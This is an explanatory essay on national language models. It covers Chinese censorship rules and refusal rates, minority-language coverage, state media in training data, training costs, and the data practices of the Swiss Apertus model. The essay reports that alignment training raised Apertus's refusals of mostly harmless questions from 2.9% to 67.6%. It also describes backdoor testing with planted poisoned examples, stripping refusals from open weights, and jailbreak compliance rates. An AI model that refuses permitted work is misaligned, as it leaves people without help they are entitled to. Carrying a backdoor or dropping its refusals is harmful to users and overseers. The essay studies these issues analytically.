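After a safety test is translated from English into Thai, someone still has to decide what counts as harm. ThaiSafetyBench treats disrespect for the monarchy as harmful, and not every Thai would agree. Supporters of national models usually say that a country's own values should settle such questions. They assume that a model built in a country will carry the values of the people who live there, but the builder's location does not guarantee this.

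The assumption conflates knowledge of a culture, agreement with its people and obedience to its government. A model has some knowledge of Indian culture if it can report that many Indians think it rude to eat with the left hand. Its answers agree with Indians' views if they resemble the answers Indians give in surveys about religion or family. It shows obedience to a government if it refuses to discuss a dissident whom that government has jailed. A foreign model may describe a country's customs in accurate detail but give answers that match few of its people's opinions, while a domestic one may repeat the official line on every subject but give bad advice about local customs such as weddings.

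### What China's rules require

China is the clearest case of values set by a state, because its government wrote them into regulations. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the requirements of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as material that many other countries restrict, such as obscenity. Companies must use lawful training data, and screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content.

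Before a company releases a service that could influence public opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the regulator's count, 238 services did so in 2024. These rules do not cover tools that a company or research institute does not offer to the Chinese public. After an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that companies had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content.

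Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also badly wrong. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the jailed Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

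These refusals could reflect Chinese text or Chinese customers' tastes rather than government influence. But refusals differed much more between Chinese and American models than between Chinese and English questions to the same model. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, where a general cultural reserve should have shown up too. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one whose tested version came out before the Measures. Pan and Xu caution that they observed existing models and cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals, and four models is a small sample. Still, obedience to the government explains the pattern better than culture does.

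### Do Chinese models speak China's minority languages?

A state that sets values in the name of the whole nation may neglect parts of it. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026), first released in April 2025, compared six Chinese open-weight models, including Qwen2.5 and two DeepSeek models, with four Western ones, including Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, on 21 languages and variants. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers asked whether the Chinese models were better at China's languages than the Western models were, since Chinese developers can more easily get text in those languages. They did not expect any model to handle Tibetan as well as Mandarin.

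One experiment used 997 English sentences with professional translations and measured

information parity = (surprise at the English text) / (surprise at the translation)

"Surprise" is the sum of −log(*p*) over all the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model's surprise is 40 for an English sentence, 50 for the French version and 160 for the Uyghur one, French scores 40/50 = 0.8 and Uyghur scores 40/160 = 0.25. Chinese models scored higher than Western ones in Mandarin and Cantonese, but both groups scored low in Tibetan, Uyghur and Jingpho. Across the 18 languages and variants in this experiment, the two groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.93.

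In a second experiment the models answered 900 reading questions in each of 17 languages, and the correlation rose to 0.99. In Tibetan most models did little better than guessing. Finally, the researchers asked the models to name the language of web texts that Chinese scholars had collected. Most recognised at least 75% of the Tibetan and Mongolian texts, but most could not identify Uyghur, and all were bad at identifying Kazakh in the Arabic script that Kazakhs in China use. Meta's Llama 3 was the best at recognising Uyghur.

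The high correlations are not very surprising, because every developer draws on a web with plenty of French and little Tibetan. The missing home advantage is more informative. Wang and colleagues link it partly to state policy, which has promoted Mandarin as the common language since a constitutional amendment in 1982. A law passed in March 2026 requires Mandarin to be more prominent than minority languages on signs and in other public uses. But commercial habit could produce the same result. Alibaba tested Qwen2.5 on Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, which matter for its global reputation, but not on China's minority languages. The study covers only small models that anyone can download, so Baidu's closed models or larger and newer ones may do better.

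### Language politics in democracies

Elected governments also have political reasons to fund language technology. In 2022, Spain allocated €1 billion over five years to its languages, a larger share of its budget than any other European country compared in *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). The plan openly aims to dominate AI services in Latin America. The builders of Latam-GPT started partly because existing models gave Latin Americans phrases from Spain, so to them a Spanish model would be another foreign one.

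Spain's plan also funds work in Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan. Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, speculates that this may be a way for Madrid to outdo regional governments that lean towards independence. Basque speakers gain from better tools whatever the motive. But it matters who makes the decisions, because builders must choose, for example, whether to treat Valencian as a separate language or as a variety of Catalan, which Spanish politicians have long disputed.

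Thailand's government was once suspicious of the teaching of Pattani-Malay, a minority language spoken in the country's restive south, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A Thai national model could serve Bangkok well and still leave out Pattani-Malay, which would continue that policy.

Some minorities would prefer to be left out. Kayser-Bril reports fears that a model fluent in Romani could help the police eavesdrop on Roma people, although no government is paying to develop one. The fear is reasonable even without a documented case. To follow conversations in a little-known language, police have to find and pay interpreters, which limits how many people they can listen to. A good speech recogniser with translation removes most of that cost. Kayser-Bril adds, half in jest, that enthusiasts who filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine-made gibberish may have improved the island's security.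 Uyghur speakers might also have mixed feelings about a better Uyghur model.

Te Hiku Media's licence forbids surveillance, but few minorities control the recordings of their own language. The Carnegie paper argues that communities should have the right to refuse inclusion, and quotes the African scholars Angella Ndaka and Geci Karuri-Sebina, who ask, "Whose agendas dominate in the technology being developed?"

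### Do models reflect their makers' views?

In late 2024, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested 19 models for *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026). They had each model describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages, rather than asking for its opinions. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. They labelled the figures by what they stood for, such as minority rights or nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each label.

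Models from Western countries, China, Russia and the Arab countries differed roughly as one would expect. The main axis of difference, from progressive and pluralist to conservative and nationalist, accounted for 55% of the variation. Jais and Silma, designed for Arabic in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative end. The German model Teuken, whose builders wanted it to reflect European values, was an outlier at the progressive end when it answered in French or Spanish. This suggests that builders can, to some degree, give a model the values they intend.

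Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality and the environment, and Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the West than Baidu's model. A model therefore seems to reflect its maker's choices as well as its country, and a national model might reflect the choices of one ministry or university. The study could not separate the effects of training text, post-training and moderation, and it did not compare the models' answers with the opinions of ordinary people in those countries.

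*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for India, with six models built for Indian users and six general ones, including GPT-4o. It used the World Values Survey, which asks people in about 120 countries about their beliefs, and 94 Pew poll questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. The Indian models were no closer to Indian opinion than the general ones, and an average American respondent was closer to Indian values than any of the Indian models was. The Indian models did no better on questions about customs, and some adapted models did worse than the models they started from.

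The researchers also had 115 Indians write short texts, on subjects such as a favourite festival, with suggestions from an Indian model or a general one. Both kinds of suggestion made the writing more Western or made Indian life seem exotic. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of text by Indian writers about Indian life, especially for pre-training. The Indian models they tested had at most 24 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. A national average is also a crude target for a country as varied as India, and if most people in a survey are hostile to a minority, a model that matches them is not obviously better.

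### When local text is government text

Even a small amount of text in the local language can shift a model's politics. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, continued the pre-training of Meta's Llama 2 13B on Chinese articles that the state had scripted for newspapers. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, while the model with the most training on scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

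The last text a model is trained on has extra influence, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in a normal training run. But Waight and colleagues found similar signs in commercial models. When research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 and found the same pattern, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

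The risk is greatest for languages with little other text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for state-funded media sites in a large public collection of web pages that developers use for pre-training. The table shows five of the languages with the highest shares. "Government-controlled" excludes public broadcasters with editorial independence.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Government-controlled, share of those |
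|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

About a tenth of all the Uyghur pages (17.8% × 58.5%) come from controlled outlets. Some of these outlets may be American, because the database Li and colleagues used now counts Radio Free Asia's parent agency as controlled. In January 2026 a Serbian official announced a national model, calling it an instrument of "state sovereignty". If its builders rely on the open web, they will collect a good deal of the government's own news.

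Retrieval has the same weakness. When Li and colleagues supplied models with a country's state media for questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that 16.7% of AI systems' citations went to state-controlled outlets when users asked in a country's own language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

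Agarwal and colleagues found that local training barely moved models towards the opinions of Indians, while Waight and colleagues found that it easily moved a model towards the Chinese government's positions. The kind of text probably explains much of the difference. State news repeats the same phrases about a few subjects, so models learn them easily, whereas people seldom write down what they think about family or authority. If so, models can be taught a government's positions more easily than the values of the population.

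Builders can filter propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose makers removed Russian state propaganda, with special attention to topics such as LGBT rights, on which Russian law suppresses one side. Their reasoning is sound, but a government could use the same method to remove its critics' writing. Filtering by website would also miss most state material, since only 12% of the pages that Waight and colleagues traced to Chinese state text were on known government or news sites.

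### Who can contest the choice

Defenders of national models reply that foreign models also carry values, chosen by a few people at a company abroad. A citizen who dislikes how a national model treats religion can complain to an elected representative or go to court, but has no vote at OpenAI. Buyl and colleagues partly support this argument. They consider neutrality impossible to define and warn that rules enforcing it invite political abuse, so they favour openness about design choices and a variety of models, including home-grown ones.

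The reply works only where citizens can change the rules. China's Measures are public and let users complain about illegal content, but complaints go to the authorities who enforce the rules, and users cannot challenge the rules this way. In a democracy, voters can influence a model's behaviour through elections only if someone has written down how it should behave.

The Swiss have gone furthest among the national projects described here. For controversial subjects, the Apertus team wrote an 11-article Swiss AI Charter that draws on traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and published it in full in *Apertus* (2025). Another model scored possible answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter, and the team trained Apertus to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The scoring model was Qwen3-32B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so a Chinese model determined how the charter was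 applied. The team checked that it could tell good answers from deliberately worsened ones, but that test doesn't measure political leanings.

The team also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Average agreement was 97.3%, leaving out neutral answers. But few people would object to "clear, accurate, and useful responses", and the team recruited respondents online and through a university laboratory after it had written the articles. Respondents ranked facts and sound reasoning first and collective decision-making, perhaps the most distinctively Swiss article, near the bottom. The team planned to open the charter to wider participation.

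*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a fuller consultation. Participants voted on rules that other members of the public had proposed for a chatbot, and could add their own. Anthropic, an American company, helped organise it, so a foreign provider can consult people too, although it chooses whom to ask.

Voting does not protect minorities, because a rule can win 95% approval while every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population opposes it. Builders could count each group's votes separately, or let its representatives block rules and data that concern it. The Carnegie paper recommends consulting communities in earnest, not through market research, and settling at the outset who makes decisions about their data. Te Hiku's language specialists can similarly refuse to release a faulty speech recogniser, but they work for a community's own organisation. Examples of national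 projects that give minorities such a veto are hard to find.

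## What does each motive require technically?

The motives call for different technical choices, and few of them require training a model from scratch. A community's veto over its recordings works only before training starts, because nobody can reliably remove a recording from a finished model's weights. A ministry that fears losing access to a model can use one whose training history is unknown, as long as it has the weights and the hardware to run them.

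| Motive | What to hold | What to train | What to check | Cheapest adequate route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued access | Weights, machines, staff | Nothing | Whether work continues with the foreign service switched off | Host an open-weight model |
| Confidentiality | Requests, logs and files under domestic law | Nothing | Who can read the logs, and whose courts the host answers to | Host an open-weight model, with retrieval |
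| Trust in hidden behaviour | The full training data and code | Nothing, if a fully open model is good enough | The data, and the model's behaviour under attack | Adopt a fully open model and test it |
| Local knowledge | Local text | Continued pre-training, where the base model is weak | Scores before and after, in the language | Retrieval, then continued pre-training |
| Values | Written rules | Post-training only | Local people's judgements, including of wrongful refusals | Post-train an open-weight model |
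| Rights over data | Recordings and records of consent | Only on material whose owners agreed | Who agreed, and to which uses | Adapt a small open model for one task |

### Access and confidentiality

The weights of the larger Apertus 1.5 model would fit on a laptop's drive. They take up 132 gigabytes, according to EPFL, without the extra data that developers need to resume training. A ministry or other organisation that runs the model for many people needs server chips and staff who can find faults in the software around it. Before the release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested whether Apertus 1.5 was ready to use. One firm, OnPrem.ai, found that a wrong setting let the model make up the result of an outside program it had called.

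The ministry can use outside hosts instead of owning the machines. EPFL timed six providers serving the same Apertus model and measured speeds of 30 to 68 tokens a second. A customer could switch between them without changing models, which is impossible with a closed model that only its maker sells. Contracts with two hosts beyond the reach of the government it fears may therefore protect the ministry's access almost as well as its own server room would, and need fewer staff.

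Confidentiality depends on where the requests go and who can read them, so the customer doesn't strictly need the weights. A closed model would do if its vendor ran it on the customer's premises and no foreign court could reach the data. But local hosting doesn't remove the risk of inversion attacks, which Lu and colleagues describe, where someone reconstructs private prompts or training data from a model's outputs. A ministry that trains a model on its case files therefore exposes them to anyone allowed to question the model. It is safer to keep the files out of training and in a document store, where software can check each employee's permissions before every search.

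### The price of local knowledge

A government that needs a model with knowledge of its country may have to pay for training, and the price depends mainly on the amount of text. Developers measure computing in GPU-hours, each equal to one specialised chip working for an hour. Lu and colleagues list the GPU-hours for two models with 70 billion parameters each. Apertus was trained from scratch, and the third version of SEA-LION was adapted from a Llama model. They also report that Olmo 3.1, an American open model, took about 1.376 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.75 million, or $2 an hour.

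| | Apertus 70B, from scratch | SEA-LION v3 70B, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | About 15 trillion | About 200 billion |
| GPU-hours | About 6 million | 76,160 |
| GPU-hours per million tokens | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | About $12 million | About $152,000 |

Both teams used nearly the same chip time per token, as the formula C ≈ 6ND predicts for models of equal size. Almost all of the 79-fold difference in total chip time therefore comes from the amount of training text. This comparison treats two types of chip as equal, which is roughly right. NTT DATA's estimate for training a model of this size from scratch works out to 0.06 GPU-hours per million tokens, over six times faster than either team. The estimate probably assumes that the chips run at their theoretical maximum.

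These figures count only the final run. A team also pays for earlier experiments and failed attempts. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that total development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. That would put Apertus at $14 million to $48 million and the SEA-LION adaptation at about $180,000 to $610,000. Even this range may be too low, since EPFL logged about 2 million GPU-hours of production runs for Apertus 1.5 but the project was given 9 million. The team had to discard a run of the smaller model and start again. Salaries and data cost extra. AI Singapore had to interview people in the field about subjects such as rural farming, because nobody had written about them online.

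Post-training a 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION model took 1,350 GPU-hours, according to the developers' own paper, *SEA-LION* (2025). That comes to about $2,700, a useful estimate of the price of post-training a small model. Lu and colleagues also list this model, with 200 billion tokens of continued pre-training and the same 1,350 GPU-hours, but those hours can't include the pre-training because no chip of that type is fast enough.

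*SEA-HELM* (2025) reports that Singapore's adapted 70-billion-parameter model averaged 67.1 over five languages on AI Singapore's own tests, against 64.9 for Llama 3.3, a newer Meta model of the same size that anyone could download. About two thirds of the lead came from Tamil, where the adapted model scored 63.9 and Llama 56.6. The two were level in Vietnamese. Adaptation seems to help where the base model is weak, and a government can test for those weaknesses before it pays for adaptation.

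The gain also depends on the base model. AI Singapore dropped continued pre-training for version 4.5 but returned to it for version 4.8, which it built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that the regional score rose from 46.1 to 51.6 for the model with 30 billion parameters and from 49.3 to 63.4 for the one with 120 billion. Here too, AI Singapore both trained the models and wrote the tests.

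According to *OpenSeal* (2026), developers of Southeast Asian models have typically used between 100 and 500 billion tokens for continued pre-training. The SeaLLM team changes only the small part of the model that seems to handle a particular language, and produces a separate version for each language. This could be cheaper for a country with one main language.

### Changing a model's values

Teaching a model values takes far less computing than teaching it knowledge. According to EPFL, the Apertus team trained version 1.5 to follow the Swiss AI Charter more closely. The main stage, which trained the models to prefer better answers over worse ones, took less than 12 hours on 576 chips for the larger model. That is at most about 6,900 GPU-hours, or $14,000. The larger model's score on a test of agreement with the charter rose from 50.9 to 72.2.

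In another training stage, the smaller model answered 8,354 sensitive questions. A second model read each answer alongside the charter and wrote advice on improving it, and training then moved the smaller model towards the answer it would have given with that advice. The run took two hours on 128 chips (256 GPU-hours) and cost about $500. These costs exclude the work of preparing data and choosing the method. The charter score rose from 56.8 to 66.7 on the team's own test.

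The adviser was again a Chinese model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The team also tried letting Apertus advise itself. That version followed the charter better, winning 73.2% of comparisons against 67.4% with Qwen, but it lost about 3% on mathematics, so the team kept Qwen. Builders who care most about independence could reasonably have chosen the self-advised version, which would have required no extra chips.

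Most of the cost of giving a model values therefore lies in writing the rules and checking the results with people. Checking matters because alignment can make a model refuse too many harmless questions. On a set of mostly harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the larger Apertus model refused 2.9% before reinforcement learning and preference training, and 67.6% afterwards. EPFL points out that some of the questions deserve a refusal, so the rate of wrong refusals is lower. A ministry that measured only agreement with the charter would have missed the increase.

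### Apertus and lawful training data

Apertus is the most complete example of a model built so that its training data would be known and lawful. Its makers used only text that anyone can obtain and published a list of it. The paper *Apertus* describes what they then removed.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Most developers who respect these files check them only when they collect a page. The Apertus team checked the January 2025 files of roughly the two million largest web domains. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages from every earlier collection, back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

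The team used software to replace email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, but left names in place. Classifiers scored text in nine large languages for abuse and prejudice, and the team dropped the worst 5% in each. It accepted computer code only under permissive licences. Most of the 1,811 languages had so little text that the team did not filter it for quality or toxicity, so the training text in small languages was rougher.

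The team also changed the training procedure so that the model would not recite its sources. In ordinary pre-training, the error to reduce is the model's surprise at each token, −log(pᵢ), added up over the text. The Goldfish method, which Apertus uses, multiplies each term by gᵢ:

error = −Σ gᵢ log(pᵢ)

gᵢ is 0 for about 2% of tokens and 1 for the rest. The model never learns to predict the tokens in that passage where gᵢ is 0, so it must guess them when reproducing the text. A 500-token page has about 10 such gaps. If the model guesses each one correctly 80% of the time, it has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of reproducing the whole page. For 2,000 tokens, with 40 gaps, the chance falls to about 0.01%. In a test with old books hidden in the training data up to 128 times each, the method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall.

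*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) examined the training-data summaries that developers publish under the EU's AI Act and gave Apertus 92.9% for transparency, the highest score in the assessment. The Apertus team does not claim that its documents satisfy any legal duty, and "lawful" here should not be read as a claim that they do.

### What those rules cost in ability

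Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested whether respecting opt-outs makes a model perform worse. They trained one small model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and another on the same collection without the sites that had opted out. Over ten tests of general knowledge and language, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%, which is no real difference. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%.

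The opt-outs hurt performance in some areas. The model trained without those sites was worse at facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and more likely to accept deliberately falsified claims. Continuing a model's training with the medical sites restored noticeably improved its medical knowledge. Several of the researchers also lead Apertus, so they had an interest in finding that opt-outs do little harm. Their models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might make better use of the missing sources.

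Apertus is much further behind its rivals than this experiment suggests. On MMLU, a standard exam in school and university subjects, EPFL reports 76.5% for the larger Apertus 1.5 model and 90.5% for Google's Gemma 4, although Gemma has less than half as many parameters. Gemma also leads by 77.8% to 69.8% on SwitzerlandQA, a test of Swiss regional knowledge that the Apertus team wrote. A government that wanted only a model with good knowledge of Switzerland would do better to download Gemma.

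K2-V2, another model of the same size whose makers publish their data, scores 88.1% on MMLU, so openness alone doesn't explain the gap. Some of the causes are engineering decisions. The team concluded that it had probably set the original model's learning rate, the size of each correction during training, too low. It also stopped the larger model's extra training at half the planned number of tokens to free computing time for the next version. Using only public data may matter as well. Damiano Binaghi of the Ticino company Artificialy told Swissinfo that commercial developers often use licensed or undisclosed data, and that doing without it can leave a slight gap in quality. Nobody seems to have measured that effect separately.

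The investment improved Romansh translation. In a blind test, bilingual raters scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, from 0 to 100. The small Apertus 1.5 model got 77.1, up from 51.8 for its predecessor. EuroLLM, a European model, got 3.5 and Mistral's Ministral got 0. The raters came from the team and its professional contacts, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. EPFL credits the improvement to targeted post-training, which anyone with good Romansh text could also do using another developer's model weights.

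### Does known data reveal hidden behaviour?

Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that it chose Apertus as one base for SEA-LION because it was important for research to know exactly what data the developers had used. Because that data is published, outsiders can search it for planted phrases. The Apertus team also added a few artificial examples of poisoned text and published them, so others can test whether they affected the model. The training data for Gemma and Qwen isn't published, so a government that downloads either one can only observe how the model behaves.

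But a model's training data does not always explain its behaviour. Apertus 1.5 sometimes says that another company made it, mostly in lower-resource languages. EPFL searched the post-training data and found nothing that would teach this. It suspects the cause is text written by other companies' models, which can pass on traits even after developers remove every obvious trace of them. If so, a harmful trait might get in the same way, and the list of sources would not reveal it.

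Records can also be wrong. The smaller model's discarded run left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code, because the files were scattered over personal folders and nobody had a complete list. The team noticed because the model got worse. A missing or added file that didn't affect test scores would be harder to catch.

A government worried about backdoors needs both the training data and hostile testing. EPFL's team tested versions of each candidate model with the refusals removed, to see what they could do for someone with bad intentions, and gave outside evaluators access to those versions. A defence ministry could commission similar tests of a fully open model for much less than the $12 million or more that training its own would cost. It should still keep any model away from systems where one bad output could do serious damage, since neither inspecting the data nor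 testing the model proves that there is no backdoor.

### Opting out is different from consent

Even Apertus's rules on data rights fall well short of what groups like Te Hiku Media want. If a site has no robots.txt file, or the file can't be found, the team treats that as permission to use its pages. For one large collection of web pages with images, EPFL compared this rule with a stricter one that accepted pages only from domains already in its database of robots.txt files. The existing rule removed about 2% of the collection, and the stricter one would have removed about 96%. Requiring each owner's consent would presumably leave even less.

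An opt-out also covers only the website itself, not copies of its text elsewhere. After removing the sites that had opted out, Fan and colleagues found that 0.267% of documents still shared a run of 50 tokens with the *New York Times*, down from 0.354%. The remaining overlap was mostly due to other sites republishing its articles. A community that blocks crawlers from its own archive has the same problem if someone has posted its stories elsewhere. A new opt-out affects only future models, so blocking crawlers today doesn't change the Apertus weights that people have already downloaded.

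It is therefore quite practical to get consent for the data behind a single tool, but close to impossible at the scale of pre-training. The easiest way to respect rights over data is to start from an existing model and choose a task that needs only a few dozen or a few hundred hours of recordings.

### Where the requirements conflict

Open release conflicts with community control. The makers of Apertus exclude image and audio collections whose licences forbid commercial use or require users to share modified versions on the same terms. The African NOODL licence has the second condition, and Te Hiku's licence is stricter still, so a model like Apertus could not use data under either. When a community protects its best recordings this way, the national builders who respect licences most carefully have to train on unprotected material in its language from the web. There may be no fix, because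 Apertus publishes its data so that outsiders can check it, while Te Hiku withholds its data to prevent exploitation. A national builder could instead offer a separate module, trained on the protected recordings, which the community would own and host.

Limiting a model to training data with clear provenance reduces its ability, though by less than the raw scores suggest. If Fan and colleagues are right, honouring opt-outs only slightly reduces general knowledge. Medicine is an important exception, since a health ministry is among the most likely to want documented data. It could license medical publications, add them in a later stage of training and publish their titles but not their text. Outsiders would then know the sources but could no longer repeat the training, which is a reasonable compromise for a hospital but a bad one for a defence ministry.

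Adaptation conflicts with safety because further training can weaken a model's refusals along with its other abilities. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model, for example, lost much of its ability to read long documents this way. After training to extend that ability, it scored 54.8% on a test with inputs of 256,000 tokens. Ordinary instruction training then cut the score to 8.3%, and a special repair stage brought it back to 44.9%. The team could repair the loss because it had a test that revealed it, but builders who adapt a model without safety tests in the local language have no such warning when refusals weaken.

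Openness makes this worse, since anyone with the weights can deliberately remove the refusals. In a test using harmful requests and attempts to get past refusals, the larger Apertus model complied 29.1% of the time, against 1.6% for a small Qwen model. EPFL says the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited ability. That defence gets weaker as the model improves. If a fully open model caught up with the frontier, it would need better protection than Apertus has, or its makers would have to stop releasing the weights, which would make it unsuitable for the ministries that want a copy.

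### A ministry that fears losing access

A benefits ministry outside the United States might draft 10,000 letters a day with an American model and worry about another order like the one in June 2026. Its motive is continued access, so it needs model weights, machines and staff, but it does not need to train anything yet.

Ten thousand letters of 500 tokens each add up to 5 million tokens a day, or about 174 a second over eight hours. SEA-LION's 27-billion-parameter model produces 50 to 70 tokens a second for one user, so the ministry would need to generate about three letters at once. One high-end chip can handle several requests at the same time, so one would probably be enough, with a second in case of breakdowns. At $2 an hour each, running two chips all year would cost about $35,000, and a few engineers would cost several times as much.

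The ministry should pick two open-weight models from different countries, give both a few hundred old letters to redraft, and have caseworkers mark the results. It should keep copies of both sets of weights, and of the software to run them, in two places. It should also switch to this reserve for one day a month, because staff who have never used it will not manage in a real cut-off. If the country has a national model, it can be one of the two if it passes the same test.

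The plan could change in two cases. If the caseworkers reject both models' command of the language, the ministry also has a local-knowledge problem and should expect to pay a few hundred thousand dollars to adapt a model, preferably with other ministries. If the ministry fears that foreign developers will stop publishing weights altogether, someone in the country must know how to pre-train a model, and practising on a small one is fairly cheap. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 took about 225,000 GPU-hours for its main 4 trillion tokens, so a trillion tokens would take about 56,000 GPU-hours and cost about $112,000. Singapore learned to pre-train in much the same way. Such a run makes more sense as an expense for a national research institute than for a benefits office.

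### A small community that wants to govern its own tools

A language might have 3,000 speakers, most of them elderly, and a local archive with hundreds of hours of tape that younger people want to search. A large company might one day add the language to its products, but the community wants to decide how its elders' recordings are used, so it settles consent before choosing a model.

Before anyone records or transcribes anything, the community decides who speaks for it, which uses it allows, whether outsiders may pay for access, and what happens when a speaker or a speaker's family changes their mind. Existing tapes require the same decisions, since people who spoke to a radio interviewer in 1985 did not agree to have their recordings used to train software. Families may refuse permission, which will make the tool somewhat worse.

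The tool should be a speech recogniser, since the community has far too little text for a chatbot. If each hour of tape takes six hours to transcribe, 50 hours of tape means paying fluent speakers for 300 hours of work, probably the largest item in the budget. Computing is a small item, because Singapore used only 1,024 to 1,350 GPU-hours even to post-train text models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and a speech recogniser trained on this little data should need much less.

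The community keeps the weights as private as the tapes, because the model was trained on the tapes and might reveal some of their content. It hosts the recogniser on one machine and lets schools and researchers send audio under a written agreement. A panel of speakers from each village tests every version and can block its release. Because the recogniser is small, the community can delete a tape that a family withdraws and retrain in a day or two, which the maker of a large model is unlikely to do for one family.

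Under this arrangement, the recogniser will not be built into phones unless the community reaches an agreement with Apple or Google. Companies may already have collected whatever is on the open web in the language, and a robots.txt file on the archive's site will keep out only the crawlers that respect it. If most speakers would rather have a good phone assistant soon than control over the recordings, the community should publish the data under an open licence and invite every developer to use it. That choice can't be reversed, so it makes sense to build the small tool first.
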